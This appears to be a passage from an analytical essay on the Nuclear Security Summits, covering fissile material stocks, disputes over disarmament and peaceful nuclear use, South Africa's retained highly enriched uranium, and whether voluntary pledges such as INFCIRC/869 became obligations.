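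These estimates are compatible. There is more than twice as much HEU as separated plutonium, so a combined figure lies much closer to the 98% for HEU than to the 50% for plutonium. Applying Findlay's two shares to today's tonnages gives a combined share of 83%.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, published the latest estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). These estimates seem at first to lower the military share a good deal. The panel counted about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. It classes 1,100 tonnes of the HEU, but only 140 tonnes of the plutonium, as in weapons or available for them, which is 69% of the combined total.

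The lower figure comes mainly from a narrower definition. Malin counted all material held by armed forces, including retired weapons and naval fuel. IPFM excludes naval fuel and material that governments have promised not to return to weapons. Tables that IPFM researchers contributed to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) list most of the excluded material, so it can be added back. The additional HEU is about 85 tonnes in the American naval reserve, 6 tonnes for Indian naval reactors and 16 tonnes that the United States intends to dilute. The additional plutonium is about 49 tonnes of American and 40 tonnes of Russian surplus.

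| Material | World total | In weapons or available for them | With naval fuel and weapons-programme surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 1,240 t | 1,100 t (89%) | about 1,205 t (97%) |
| Separated plutonium | 570 t | 140 t (25%) | about 230 t (40%) |
| Both | 1,810 t | 1,240 t (69%) | about 1,435 t (79%) |

On the broader definition, about four-fifths of the material is still military. The estimate for Russia's HEU alone has a margin of error of 120 tonnes, more than three times all the HEU in civilian use worldwide. Non-nuclear-weapon states held about 4 tonnes of HEU at the beginning of 2025, all of it under international safeguards. Brazil's complaint that military stocks lack outside oversight was well founded.

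But the phrase "relatively small quantity" is accurate only for HEU. Most of the world's separated plutonium is civilian. Britain has declared about 117 tonnes of it, France 99 and Russia 66, and Japan owns another 44. The sixteen did not mention these stocks, and the summits did little about them. IPS's *Strange Spectacle* (2016) listed them among the things the final summit left untouched, along with military material, more than 15,000 warheads and the continuing production of HEU and plutonium.

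The claim that eliminating nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee holds only for their use by governments. Elimination would not stop terrorists from building a bomb out of stolen civilian plutonium. Dismantling warheads also leaves nuclear material that somebody has to guard. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), most surplus American plutonium is still in the form of weapon components.

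### Two replies from Harvard

In the run-up to the 2014 summit, some were urging the leaders to take up disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. A week before it met, Matthew Bunn of the Belfer Center argued in *Nuclear Security is the Foundation for the Three Pillars* (2014) that security came first because all three depended on it. He wrote that the nuclear powers will not dismantle their last weapons if they think another state or a terrorist group might suddenly get hold of stolen ones. In his view, non-proliferation can't be relied on if a smuggled weapon or material could give somebody a nuclear capability overnight. He also argued that, after Fukushima, nuclear power will not win enough support for large-scale growth unless people believe the plants and stockpiles are safe and secure.

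The point about disarmament is plausible, but it applies only to the last stage. Fear of theft might make a government hesitate to give up its last ten warheads, but it doesn't explain why a government with several thousand can't give up half of them. Bunn's reasoning also doesn't support a civilian agenda, since he was writing as much about the security of weapons as about anything else. The sixteen could have accepted all of it and still asked why the summits barely addressed the arsenals.

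Three days after the last summit, Bunn's colleague Malin replied directly to the sixteen. He agreed that the four summits had left a gap by devoting very little effort to military nuclear material. Armed forces keep their material under greater secrecy than civilian operators do and account for it less to outsiders. Much of it is in bulk-processing plants, which past smuggling cases suggest may be vulnerable to theft. Malin found it understandable that other countries resented being told to do as the nuclear powers said and not as they did.

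He objected to neglecting civilian material until the world had disarmed, because there was enough of it for hundreds of bombs and some was poorly protected. The sixteen had not quite proposed that. They objected to efforts that were "confined" to civilian material, and Brazil's foreign ministry said the country took part in the summits because it agreed that nuclear material needed the best possible protection. But the sixteen were wrong to claim that security "cannot be strengthened" by securing civilian material alone. Matchett credits the summits with removing more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from civilian use, and Holgate counted 17 countries that gave up all their HEU.

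1,500 kilograms is less than a tenth of one percent of 1,810 tonnes. Tonnage is a poor measure of the danger, though, because a few dozen kilograms of HEU may be enough for a bomb, and a thief will look for the most weakly guarded stock. One of the stocks removed was in Kharkiv. The United States asked Ukraine's president to give it up in 2010, the removal was complete in 2012, and Russia's war against Ukraine began in 2014. Nobody could have removed that material before the war on a timetable set by disarmament talks.

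Malin also thought the statement would "hit a lot harder" if its signatories had done everything they could at home. He mentioned South Africa's stock of HEU and the security pledges and treaties that several other signatories had not joined. He thought that even on disarmament the group showed some of the sanctimony it disliked in the nuclear powers. The sixteen regretted that the test ban treaty was not in force, yet one of them, Egypt, had refused to ratify it, and the treaty could not enter into force without Egypt's ratification.

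This is a good reason to be sceptical of some of the signatories, but it does not affect their main point, because the military stocks would be just as large if Egypt had ratified every treaty on Malin's list. Well-placed American organisations made a similar point about coverage. NTI, whose staff had included Holgate, argued in its review of the 2014 summit that a global security system should cover all weapons-usable material, including military stocks.

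### What happened in the other forums

The United States argued that disarmament had its own meetings. That was reasonable enough in 2010. The United States and Russia had signed New START a few days before the Washington summit, and in May the NPT review conference agreed on a final document.

That argument was much less convincing by 2014. Holgate recalled that negotiating and ratifying the New START treaty had exhausted both governments, and that the administration "ran out of tools" for getting another treaty through Congress. Other countries had been waiting for at least one more round of American and Russian cuts before they would join in. When it became clear that there would be none, they brought their frustration to the summits. In late 2015 the UN General Assembly, with the support of 138 countries, set up a working group on legal measures for a world without nuclear weapons. IPS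 reported in April 2016 that the United States and the other nuclear-armed states were boycotting the group, which was meeting in Geneva, one of the two places where Holgate said the debate belonged.

There is no sign that the summits caused disarmament to stall. According to Holgate, the obstacles were Congress and relations with Russia, and disarmament would probably have stalled even if Obama had never held a summit. But the organisers did keep disarmament out of the one nuclear meeting that presidents regularly attended, and sent it to forums where they and others were not prepared to negotiate. Matchett adds that many governments saw their exclusion from the summits as similar to their exclusion from decisions about the nuclear powers' weapons. In 2017 more than 120 states adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

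NPT members have not agreed on a final document since 2010. The 2015 review conference failed over an issue Egypt had raised in Washington five years earlier, a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. According to Davenport (2015), in *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting*, the United States and two of its allies could not accept the process for convening a conference on the zone, for which Egypt had proposed deadlines. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

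The third failure came in May 2026, three months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said no one had "blocked consensus" but called this line a very important reason for the outcome. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in Newsday, said Washington had insisted on naming Iran for breaking its obligations. Iran wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites, but the draft did not.

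The reported breaking point was not a disarmament commitment in any of the three years, so these failures were not simply a revolt by the non-nuclear states. But each failure also meant that nothing in the draft on disarmament was adopted, and the next conference is not until 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers afterwards that it was "simply wrong" to assume others would keep their non-proliferation obligations if the nuclear powers did not carry out their own on disarmament, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*.

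Nuclear arsenals have begun to grow again. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total was lower than a year before only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old warheads. The number in military stockpiles, ready for potential use, rose by roughly 130 to about 9,745. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces.

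Work on eliminating surplus material has also stalled. The United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. In October Russia formally left the agreement under which both countries were to dispose of plutonium from their weapons programmes, having suspended it in 2016. According to IPFM, France has said it will make new weapons as necessary from material it took out of its arsenal in the 1990s, so that reduction was not irreversible in the way the sixteen had requested.

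## Could security measures restrict peaceful nuclear programmes?

A country that wants a power reactor, a research reactor or a radiotherapy machine usually has to buy it from abroad. Measures against terrorism could make the purchase more expensive, since somebody has to pay for guards, barriers and a trained regulator. They could also lead suppliers to refuse to sell to a buyer that had not adopted some security standard. Governments could also decide that a material such as highly enriched uranium (HEU) was too dangerous for civilian use, and press countries that held it lawfully to give it up.

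Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's leading nuclear policymaker for most of the two decades before 2015, argued that nobody should use the IAEA to undermine other countries' "basic right" to a nuclear industry by setting expensive and restrictive security standards. His comments appeared in *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*, an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, an American non-profit newsroom. Nayan (2012) recalled in *The Non-Aligned Movement and Nuclear Security* that non-aligned states at first went further, seeing talk of nuclear terrorism as a way to disrupt the energy programmes of the developing world.

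### What Article IV protects

Article IV of the NPT protects the parties' right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article sets no ceiling on enrichment and does not mention HEU. On the usual reading, a non-nuclear-weapon state may enrich uranium to any level if the purpose is peaceful and IAEA inspectors can check it. At the Seoul summit, South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, said his country's obligations allowed peaceful enrichment "irrespective of the enrichment level".

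But Article IV doesn't oblige a government to make any particular sale, and exporters have long attached conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting states in the 1970s, has expected buyers to protect nuclear material against theft since it published its first guidelines in 1978. Security was therefore a condition of supply some thirty years before the first summit in Washington.

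Egypt, then chair of the Non-Aligned Movement, complained about restrictions at the NPT review conference on 5 May 2010, three weeks after the first summit. In *Address by H.E. Ahmed Aboul-Gheit*, Aboul-Gheit (2010) objected to "unwarranted restrictions" on the material and equipment that non-nuclear-weapon states needed for peaceful programmes. He said that the growing demand for nuclear energy must not become a reason for new limits "under the pretext of proliferation prevention". His examples included the demand that buyers first accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and an international fuel bank, which he thought would make suppliers' bad practices permanent.

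Both examples concern non-proliferation. Aboul-Gheit did not mention the summit or theft by terrorists, and other Egyptian officials had separated nuclear security from non-proliferation. A leaked American cable, the U.S. Embassy Cairo's *Demarche Delivered On Nuclear Security Summit Sherpas* (2010), describes a meeting that January with Khaled Shamaa, a disarmament official at the Egyptian foreign ministry. He welcomed the U.S. administration's focus on security rather than proliferation. He also wanted help for states to build capacity and a framework flexible enough for their different circumstances.

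By 2016 Egypt was applying the same argument to security. In the national statement published by the Nuclear Security Summit, its delegation called nuclear security "a cooperative and not a restrictive objective" that should put no conditions on peaceful use. In *Statement of the Arab Republic of Egypt*, delivered at an IAEA conference that December, the diplomat Badr (2016) took nuclear security to mean physically protecting material and facilities in line with the agency's guidance. He rejected restrictions on types of technology or material "under the pretext of nuclear security". Egypt made much the same point at the agency's next conference, in February 2020.

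Badr's definition separates two kinds of measures in the summits' programme. Egypt could accept better fences, guards and training without giving up anything it claimed under Article IV. But phasing out HEU limits which material a country may use, however well the country guards it.

### The G77 and the word "hamper"

The Group of 77 voiced this worry before the summits began, in a sentence that its ambassadors repeat at the IAEA with small changes. In March 2009, a month before Obama's speech in Prague, the G-77 (2009) told the agency's Board that safety and security considerations "should not be used to hamper" peaceful uses. At the same meeting it insisted that the agency's guidance for countries starting nuclear power programmes was not binding and must not restrict technical cooperation. In a debate about schemes to guarantee supplies of reactor fuel, it also rejected attempts to discourage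 "certain peaceful nuclear activities".

The words "be used to" suggest that somebody might restrict peaceful uses on purpose. Later versions dropped those words and so also cover unintended restrictions. In September 2021 the G-77 (2021) said that security considerations "should not hamper" peaceful uses or international cooperation on them, and named the agency's technical cooperation programme. By April 2025 the G-77's list had grown to include the production, transfer and use of nuclear and other radioactive material, and the exchange of nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The G-77 (2026) repeated this version almost word for word to the Board in March 2026.

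A government can use the formula and still support nuclear security. According to the IAEA record, Indonesia's delegate used it at the General Conference in September 2010, just after saying that his country had ratified the 2005 Amendment to the physical protection convention. He also welcomed the agency's help with Indonesia's security plan.

In recent years the group has applied the formula to small modular reactors, which produce a fraction of a normal power station's output. Their makers intend to build much of each reactor in a factory and hope to sell to countries with small electricity grids, some of which have never run a reactor. Since many buyers would receive the same design, some engineers want it to include safety systems, defences against attack and equipment for IAEA inspectors from the beginning, which is cheaper than altering a finished plant.

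The Group of 77 has a "principled concern" about this "holistic or integrated approach", probably for legal reasons. Most states have accepted safeguards in binding agreements, whereas the group regards security as each state's exclusive responsibility. If one package contained both, a buyer might have to accept security features that no treaty required. In 2026 the group added that safety and security considerations for small modular reactors must not become "preconditions" for peaceful use. It also noted that the IAEA's staff had stopped using the phrase in their safety and security reports after consulting member states, as several had requested. The group can therefore at least influence how the agency describes its work. It also requested equitable access to artificial intelligence in nuclear security and consultations on how the agency itself would use it.

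Non-aligned members of the NPT took a similar position that May. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) rejected any use of safety and security measures as "a pretext or leverage" to restrict peaceful programmes. They also did not want small modular reactors to create "implicit expectations or new benchmarks" that might disadvantage developing countries. This demand goes well beyond opposing a ban, because a supplier could breach it merely by treating one security design as normal.

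### Replacing highly enriched uranium

HEU minimisation, the policy of replacing highly enriched uranium (HEU) with low-enriched uranium in civilian work, came closer than any other part of the summits' programme to restricting what a country could use.

Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments, training and making isotopes. Many older ones ran on HEU because a small core of it gives an intense flow of neutrons. Uranium at 93% enrichment contains nearly five times as much uranium-235 per kilogram as uranium at 19.75%, the usual replacement, so engineers converting a reactor need a denser fuel to fit enough uranium into fuel elements of about the same size. The extra uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons, so the reactor tends to lose some of its neutron output unless they raise its power or rearrange the core. A small number of very powerful research reactors, mostly in the United States,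 Europe and Russia, went on using HEU because no suitable fuel was dense enough, and critics of double standards could fairly point to them.

Making medical isotopes poses a separate problem. Hospitals around the world scan patients with technetium-99m, which comes from the decay of molybdenum-99. Producers make the molybdenum by placing small pieces of uranium, called targets, in a reactor and dissolving them afterwards. Nearly all of it comes from splitting uranium-235, so a target with less of that isotope yields less molybdenum per gram of uranium. Producers then need more targets or denser ones, and have more uranium to process and more waste to manage. Argentina switched to low-enriched targets in 2002 and later exported its method. By 2023 all the major producers had stopped using highly enriched uranium.

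The summit leaders allowed for these difficulties. Their 2010 communiqué encouraged conversion where it was technically and economically feasible. In 2016 a group of participants led by Norway issued a joint pledge to reduce civilian HEU and, if possible, eliminate it, with voluntary reports on what they still held. The IAEA published the pledge as INFCIRC/912. South Africa was not among the original signatories.

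Richer governments often paid for security measures in poorer countries. Diehl and Humphrey report that the United States and Canada funded the conversion of Mexico's research reactor, which the IAEA carried out. Norway promised the agency's security fund $3.3 million over four years for work in developing countries, according to the White House list of promises from the first summit.

Chile gave up its HEU just before that summit. American and Chilean officials removed about 18 kilograms from two nuclear centres in and near Santiago in February 2010. The reactor at the larger site already ran on low-enriched fuel, so it could keep operating without the HEU.

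Ghana and Nigeria each had a small Chinese-built research reactor with about a kilogram of HEU in its core. Ghana, which was never invited to a summit, switched to fuel of about 13% enrichment in 2017 and returned the old core to China. Nigeria did the same in 2018. Engineers raised the power of the reactors from about 30 to 34 kilowatts to make up for the lost neutrons. The United States supported both projects, and Britain and Norway helped pay for Nigeria's.

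All three countries still had a working research reactor afterwards. Nayan had noted in 2012 that no country had gone back on conversion, although some had run into technical difficulties. But the three countries were fairly easy cases. Their stocks were small, outsiders covered much of the cost, and the HEU had no other obvious use. South Africa had far more HEU, had enriched it without American help, and had a business that used it.

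### South Africa keeps its uranium

South Africa's apartheid government built a small nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it as white rule ended. In 1990 technicians took the HEU out of the weapons, melted it down and cast it into ingots, which the country kept in a former silver vault at Pelindaba, its nuclear research centre west of Pretoria. CSIS puts the original stock at about 590 kilograms, of which some 220 remained in 2015, enough for about six bombs.

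The United States had wanted to get rid of South Africa's weapons-usable nuclear material long before the summits. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Fate of South Africa's Nuclear Material* (2015) described a struggle of almost two decades. The United States had also helped to create the problem, at least indirectly, by helping South Africa to build its first reactor, training scientists to run it and supplying weapons-grade fuel. It stopped deliveries in 1976 because it suspected that South Africa had a bomb programme.

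The US government became more anxious after two armed groups broke into Pelindaba on the night of 8 November 2007. One group of four men cut through a fence, got past an electrified wire and switched off the electricity and some of the alarms. They broke into the emergency operations centre, held one employee at gunpoint and shot another, then fled when the staff fought back and called for help. The second group breached the fence elsewhere. None of the HEU was stolen, according to Malin of the Belfer Center.

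South African officials called the raid an ordinary burglary that went wrong. American officials thought the raiders had come for the uranium and nearly succeeded, and a confidential South African security report supported this view. Nobody faced charges, so the motive remains unproven. Even if the raiders were ordinary burglars, they disabled alarms and reached the emergency centre, and better-prepared attackers might have done more. The Center for Public Integrity reported in a companion article that the raid convinced senior American officials and some independent experts that the vault lacked adequate protection.

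Obama wrote to Zuma in August 2011 and proposed that South Africa turn the ingots into low-enriched reactor fuel with American help. The two governments could then announce the deal at the Seoul summit. Zuma replied that his country needed the material and could keep it safe. In June 2013 Obama asked instead for the HEU in used reactor fuel, which the Americans considered lightly guarded. He offered 350 kilograms of fresh low-enriched fuel, worth $5 million, in exchange. He repeated the offer by letter that December, hoping to conclude the deal at The Hague in March 2014. Experts held preliminary talks, but Zuma never accepted, and he sent his foreign minister, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, to the summit in his place.

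She told reporters there that the summits should "wrap up" and leave nuclear security to the IAEA. She argued that fear of what might go wrong should not override the right to use enriched uranium peacefully. A year later, IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country* quoted her as saying that South Africa would still not hand over its material "to anybody for safekeeping".

South Africa's officials gave commercial as well as political reasons. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the nuclear programme under both the apartheid and the democratic governments, asked why the country would give away its highly enriched uranium (HEU), a valuable material that had earned it foreign exchange. Isotope sales brought in about $85 million a year. But South Africa had begun to make isotopes from low-enriched uranium in about 2009, and by American estimates it was using only about 7.5 kilograms of HEU a year and did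 not need to use any. Officials then argued that somebody might discover a new commercial use. One senior diplomat imagined a cartel of suppliers, like "OPEC to the power of ten", that would have countries that had given up their HEU at its mercy.

The figures don't support the commercial argument very well. Diluting 220 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to just under 20% would have given South Africa about a tonne of research-reactor fuel, worth roughly $15 million at the price implied by Obama's second offer. South Africa would have given up some unknown future use of the weapons-grade material, but it could have kept the reactor, the isotope business and most of the uranium's value as fuel.

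South Africa's political reasons are harder to dismiss. Minty thought small stocks like his country's were "not that important" compared with thousands of nuclear weapons, and he did not see why states that kept those weapons should lecture others. Gary Samore, the American sherpa, says he told Minty that waiting for disarmament was an excuse for doing nothing. "We need our weapons for our safety," Samore said, "and we're not going to give them up." This was unlikely to reassure anyone who already suspected the summits of protecting a nuclear monopoly.

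The dispute also stirred anger about race and history. Donald Gips, the American ambassador to South Africa until 2013, called it "a technical issue with an emotional overhang". He recalled that some senior South Africans privately attributed the pressure to a belief that Africans "cannot be trusted to keep nuclear materials". They also remembered Washington's half-hearted opposition to apartheid.

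The United States had not singled South Africa out, however. Nine other non-nuclear-weapon states, including Canada, Germany and Japan, held enough HEU for a bomb in 2015, mostly in less usable forms. Washington and its allies had asked all nine to reduce or eliminate their stocks, and Canada, Japan, Italy, Poland and Kazakhstan had publicly agreed to cut theirs.

The critics' best evidence of coercion is the Mail & Guardian's *Fissile hoard threatens key SA-US deal* (2015), which described Obama's advisers as "playing hardball" over the uranium. A threat to withhold nuclear cooperation would have been what the Group of 77 feared. But the two letters to Zuma contained offers of help and a public announcement. South Africa turned down the offers and kept its reactor and uranium.

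Xolisa Mabhongo, a former ambassador to the IAEA and by then an executive at the state nuclear corporation, said in 2015 that no incentive would change South Africa's position. Neither government has announced a removal since. Foreign experts estimated the stock at 220 kilograms, and South Africa has published no newer figure. If it had continued to use 7.5 kilograms a year, about 140 kilograms would be left in 2026. Its isotope producer has since moved to low-enriched uranium, so the amount left is probably closer to 220 kilograms. That would be about a twentieth of all the HEU in non-nuclear-weapon states.

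### Did any country lose a peaceful use?

There is no documented case of a summit measure denying a developing country a peaceful use of nuclear technology. The governments most likely to publicise such a case have not named one in their main statements on the subject, and their specific complaints are about other things.

One concern is export controls. At the 2026 review conference, the non-aligned states objected to "undue restrictions" by supplier groups they could not join, and resented some exporters' nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT. Egypt has made the same complaint about double standards, as UNIDIR's *Statement by Egypt on Peaceful Uses at the 4th Session* records. A strong example was the Nuclear Suppliers Group's earlier decision, at American urging, to exempt India from its usual rules. The 2010 summit's Work Plan avoided this dispute. Diehl and Humphrey point out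 that it encouraged suppliers to support good security but did not mention the group's guidelines.

Another complaint is about airlines, shipping companies and ports, which sometimes refuse or delay radioactive cargo. This interferes with peaceful uses because medical isotopes decay on the way. In 2009 the Group of 77 reported that refusals were continuing in all parts of the world and affected even equipment for controlling insect pests. It raised the problem again in 2021, when the pandemic had made it worse, and in 2026. Security rules may have made some carriers more cautious, but the refusals began before the summits, and the group discussed them mainly as a matter of transport safety.

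Egypt's own programme went ahead, though well behind schedule. In 2010 Egypt planned to have four nuclear power plants by 2025. In 2016 its delegation told the summit about plans for four large reactors at El-Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast, and Russia's state nuclear company began building the first in 2022. More than thirty IAEA members were at some stage of starting a nuclear power programme by March 2026, so security requirements have not put off newcomers in general. They may still have discouraged a few, but such cases would be hard to find because a government that drops a small reactor over the cost of guarding it is unlikely to announce the decision.

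The summit participants had tried from the start to address the fear that security measures would restrict peaceful programmes. In the communiqué that the White House published in 2010, they named the peaceful use of nuclear energy as a shared goal and pledged to support security practices that would not infringe states' right to it.

The IAEA argues, as Bunn did before the 2014 summit, that security makes peaceful use possible. Neighbours, lenders and suppliers are more willing to accept a reactor if they trust the people guarding it. Much of the agency's security work is practical help. In the year to June 2021 it trained more than 5,400 people from 114 states in person or through live online courses. Sri Lanka improved protection at its radiotherapy and irradiation centres under an American programme while studying whether to build a nuclear power station. Despite its warnings, Egypt told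 the 2016 summit that it was following security standards closely to help the El-Dabaa nuclear plant succeed.

The argument that good security gives a country access to nuclear technology can also alarm those it is meant to reassure, because poor security could then be a reason to withhold that technology. Someone also has to judge whether a country's security is good enough. The Group of 77 thanks the agency for its training and asks for more, but insists that each state alone is responsible for its own nuclear security. A supplier deciding whether to ship uranium is unlikely to let the buyer alone judge whether its security is adequate.

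## Did voluntary pledges create obligations outside the treaties?

A supplier that wants to check a buyer's nuclear security needs a standard, and the IAEA's recommendations are the obvious choice. Following them is optional, but in 2014 thirty-five summit participants promised to meet the recommendations' intent. Critics worried that once enough governments had made such promises, the rest might have to act as though they had signed too, or explain why they wouldn't.

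The worry began with safeguards. When the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement met at Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in July 2009, nine months before the first summit, they asked for "a clear distinction" between a state's legal obligations under its safeguards agreement and its voluntary undertakings, so that nobody could turn the voluntary ones into legal ones. Abdelaziz (2009) sent their text to the UN Security Council in *Identical letters dated 11 September 2009 from the Permanent Representative of Egypt*. The leaders probably had in mind the optional Additional Protocol, which some exporters wanted buyers to accept. The paragraph containing their request did not mention protection against theft, but it was easy to imagine voluntary security pledges becoming obligations in the same way.

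### Four kinds of commitment

States have taken on four kinds of commitment in nuclear security, and only two of them are international law.

| Commitment | Example | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | If a state breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | CPPNM and its Amendment | The negotiating states | States that ratify it | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the state has opted out |
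| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1540 | The Council's 15 members | All UN members | The Council may respond; in practice a committee asks for reports and arranges help |
| Political pledge | A gift basket | The governments leading it | Its signatories, politically but not legally | Criticism |
| IAEA guidance | The Nuclear Security Series | Experts from member states | Nobody, until a state writes it into law | Nothing |

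The CPPNM and its Amendment are the only legally binding international undertakings on the physical protection of civilian nuclear material and facilities, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. By July 2025 the convention had 165 parties, 138 of which had also joined the Amendment. The Amendment extends protection to domestic material, covers the sabotage of nuclear facilities, and provides for parties to help and inform one another when sabotage occurs.

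The Amendment binds only states that have ratified it, and those states can still limit their obligations through declarations, which the Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces under *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. Belgium declared that the Amendment's fundamental principles do not "in themselves, constitute legal obligations". Pakistan ruled out using the convention as a basis for any action that infringes its sovereign rights, unless the convention specifically provides for that action. Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and several others have opted out of the procedures for settling disputes.

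Even clear breaches have had little visible consequence. *What the data shows*, the findings of NTI's 2026 nuclear security index, lists five parties that have not sent the IAEA the treaty's required reports on their national laws: Bangladesh, India, Morocco, South Africa and Uzbekistan. Sixteen parties have not designated an authority to carry out the treaty.

The IAEA's guidance is much more detailed than the treaty. Its top-level document, the Nuclear Security Fundamentals, is short and lists twelve elements of a national security system, from laws and penalties to the assessment of threats. The Board of Governors approved it. Experts from more than 40 member states prepared the three sets of recommendations below it. More countries now contribute. NTI counts 52 on the committee that works on the guidance, including Cuba, one of the summits' sharpest critics in 2010.

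### Law from the Security Council

Resolution 1540 had already done much of what the critics feared from the summits. In 2004 the fifteen members of the Security Council, five of them permanent, adopted rules that bound every UN member state without ratification and with no way to opt out. Governments had to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and set up appropriate controls over related materials.

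According to Nayan, non-aligned countries at first opposed the resolution because they did not think the Council was the right place to legislate. A government that dislikes a treaty can bargain over the wording and, if that fails, refuse to ratify it, but the Council left most governments unable to do either. At Sharm el-Sheikh, the non-aligned leaders asked instead for proliferation concerns to be addressed through "multilaterally negotiated" and universal agreements, and for control arrangements to be open to every state.

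Many of these governments later cooperated. Nayan attributes this to their awareness that it would be catastrophic if terrorists acquired nuclear material, and reports that they began to support the committee overseeing the resolution. At The Hague, 32 participants promised to carry out the resolution in full in the *Joint Statement on Promoting Full and Universal Implementation* (Nuclear Security Summit, 2014). Six were members of the Non-Aligned Movement: Chile, Jordan, Morocco, the Philippines, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015) record in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, a progress report on the joint pledges, that the Philippines then hosted a regional workshop with Canada in Manila in July 2014.

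Thirteen non-aligned participants did not sign, among them Egypt, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The resolution bound them with or without the pledge, so not signing did not necessarily mean defying the Council. For the same reason, the others' cooperation is only weak evidence that they had come to accept the Council's way of making rules, since they may have decided that they had to tolerate it.

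In practice the duty was fairly loose. Four of the eight undertakings in the 2014 statement begin with "consider". In another, the signatories promised to encourage first reports from states that had still not sent the committee one, ten years after the Council passed the resolution. If governments could be a decade late in reporting to the Security Council, they had little to fear from neglecting a summit pledge.

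### From The Hague to an IAEA circular

The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands drafted the pledge "Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation" for the summit in The Hague. It is the best test of whether a voluntary pledge could become an obligation, because its sponsors wanted it to outlast the summits and be adopted by states outside them.

Thirty-five of the 53 participants signed the voluntary pledge. The eighteen that did not included four nuclear-armed states, Russia, China, India and Pakistan (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014, *Nations at Nuke Security Summit to Strengthen Security Framework*). Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, told reporters that the provisions were the "closest things we have to international standards for nuclear security". That description is unlikely to have reassured governments that had just declined to sign.

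The signatories made four commitments. They subscribed to the Nuclear Security Fundamentals and promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's recommendations, for example through national regulations. They promised to assess their own security, periodically invite outside reviewers and act on the reviewers' recommendations. They also promised to make sure that the people responsible for security were competent. Each was also to take at least one of fourteen further steps, such as improving cyber security or giving money to the agency's security fund.

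The promise to act on reviewers' recommendations was the most demanding, since a government makes it before it knows what the reviewers will find. But the Dutch government's letter to the agency on behalf of the group, whose Spanish version is the IAEA's *Comunicación recibida de los Países Bajos relativa al fortalecimiento de la aplicación* (2014), leaves each state to act at its own discretion. It also makes clear that the pledge does not make the agency's guidance binding.

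The Netherlands sent the letter on 9 October 2014, and on 22 October the IAEA circulated the pledge for information as INFCIRC/869. The agency did so at the Dutch government's request, without a vote by its members. The pledge had been drafted for an invitation-only summit, but any IAEA member could now subscribe to it by writing to the agency. The circular did not change the legal position of members that ignored it.

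Other governments were slow to subscribe. Cann and colleagues found that by March 2015 no government had joined the original 35, and none of the 35 had reported to the agency on what it had done. Jordan became the 36th subscriber in November 2015, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*. The IAEA's *Communication of 26 May 2016 From the Permanent Mission* (2016) records that China wrote to the agency in May 2016. India did so in June, and Switzerland followed in February 2020. All four had taken part in the summits.

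### Where could a promise become hard to refuse?

For a government that subscribed, the decisive step was domestic legislation or regulation. Cann and colleagues note that the IAEA's recommendations can become binding when states put them into national laws, regulations or multilateral agreements. A reactor operator then has to obey them, but the obligation comes from the country's own legislature or regulator, which can change it, and applies only within that country.

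Some of the pledge's content also became law through the Amendment. NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* explains that the Amendment's fundamental principles resemble the elements in the Nuclear Security Fundamentals and would become mandatory for its parties once it entered into force, which it did on 8 May 2016. Belgium reads the principles more loosely in its declaration. In any case, states had written them into the Amendment in 2005, nine years before the pledge, and they apply only to states that ratify it.

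The summits probably sped up ratification of the CPPNM Amendment. Eleven states ratified it between 11 March and 8 April 2016, around the time of the last summit, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Nicaragua's ratification completed the required 102 (Tabirian 2016, *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month*). Nicaragua's delegate had been among those who complained in Vienna in 2010 that the first summit wasn't truly international. Whatever its reasons for ratifying, Nicaragua accepted a treaty that predated the summits, not a summit pledge.

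Reporting brought voluntary and compulsory commitments closer together. The Nuclear Security Summit's 2016 *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting* suggested that states could voluntarily share information about INFCIRC/869, much as they report on Resolution 1540. It acknowledged that the number of requests for information had become a burden, and a single report would save work. But when one form covers both legal duties and optional promises, a government may find it awkward to leave the optional part blank.

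Resolution 1540 requires appropriate controls without defining them in detail, and recommendations that dozens of governments have endorsed are a natural choice for defining them. A state that never subscribed to INFCIRC/869 might then have to meet much the same standard to show that it was complying with the resolution. Suppliers might also write the standard into contracts. These are the most plausible ways the pledge could create obligations for states that never made it, though there is no sign that the 1540 Committee has held any state to INFCIRC/869.

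Otherwise, outsiders faced only reputational pressure, which many governments have tolerated. The White House urged every IAEA member to subscribe because this gave "public assurances" that nuclear material was secure. That suggested that countries that stayed out were offering less assurance. Malin of the Belfer Center named nine countries that had pressed for disarmament at the summits without joining. NTI scores countries partly on their political commitments.

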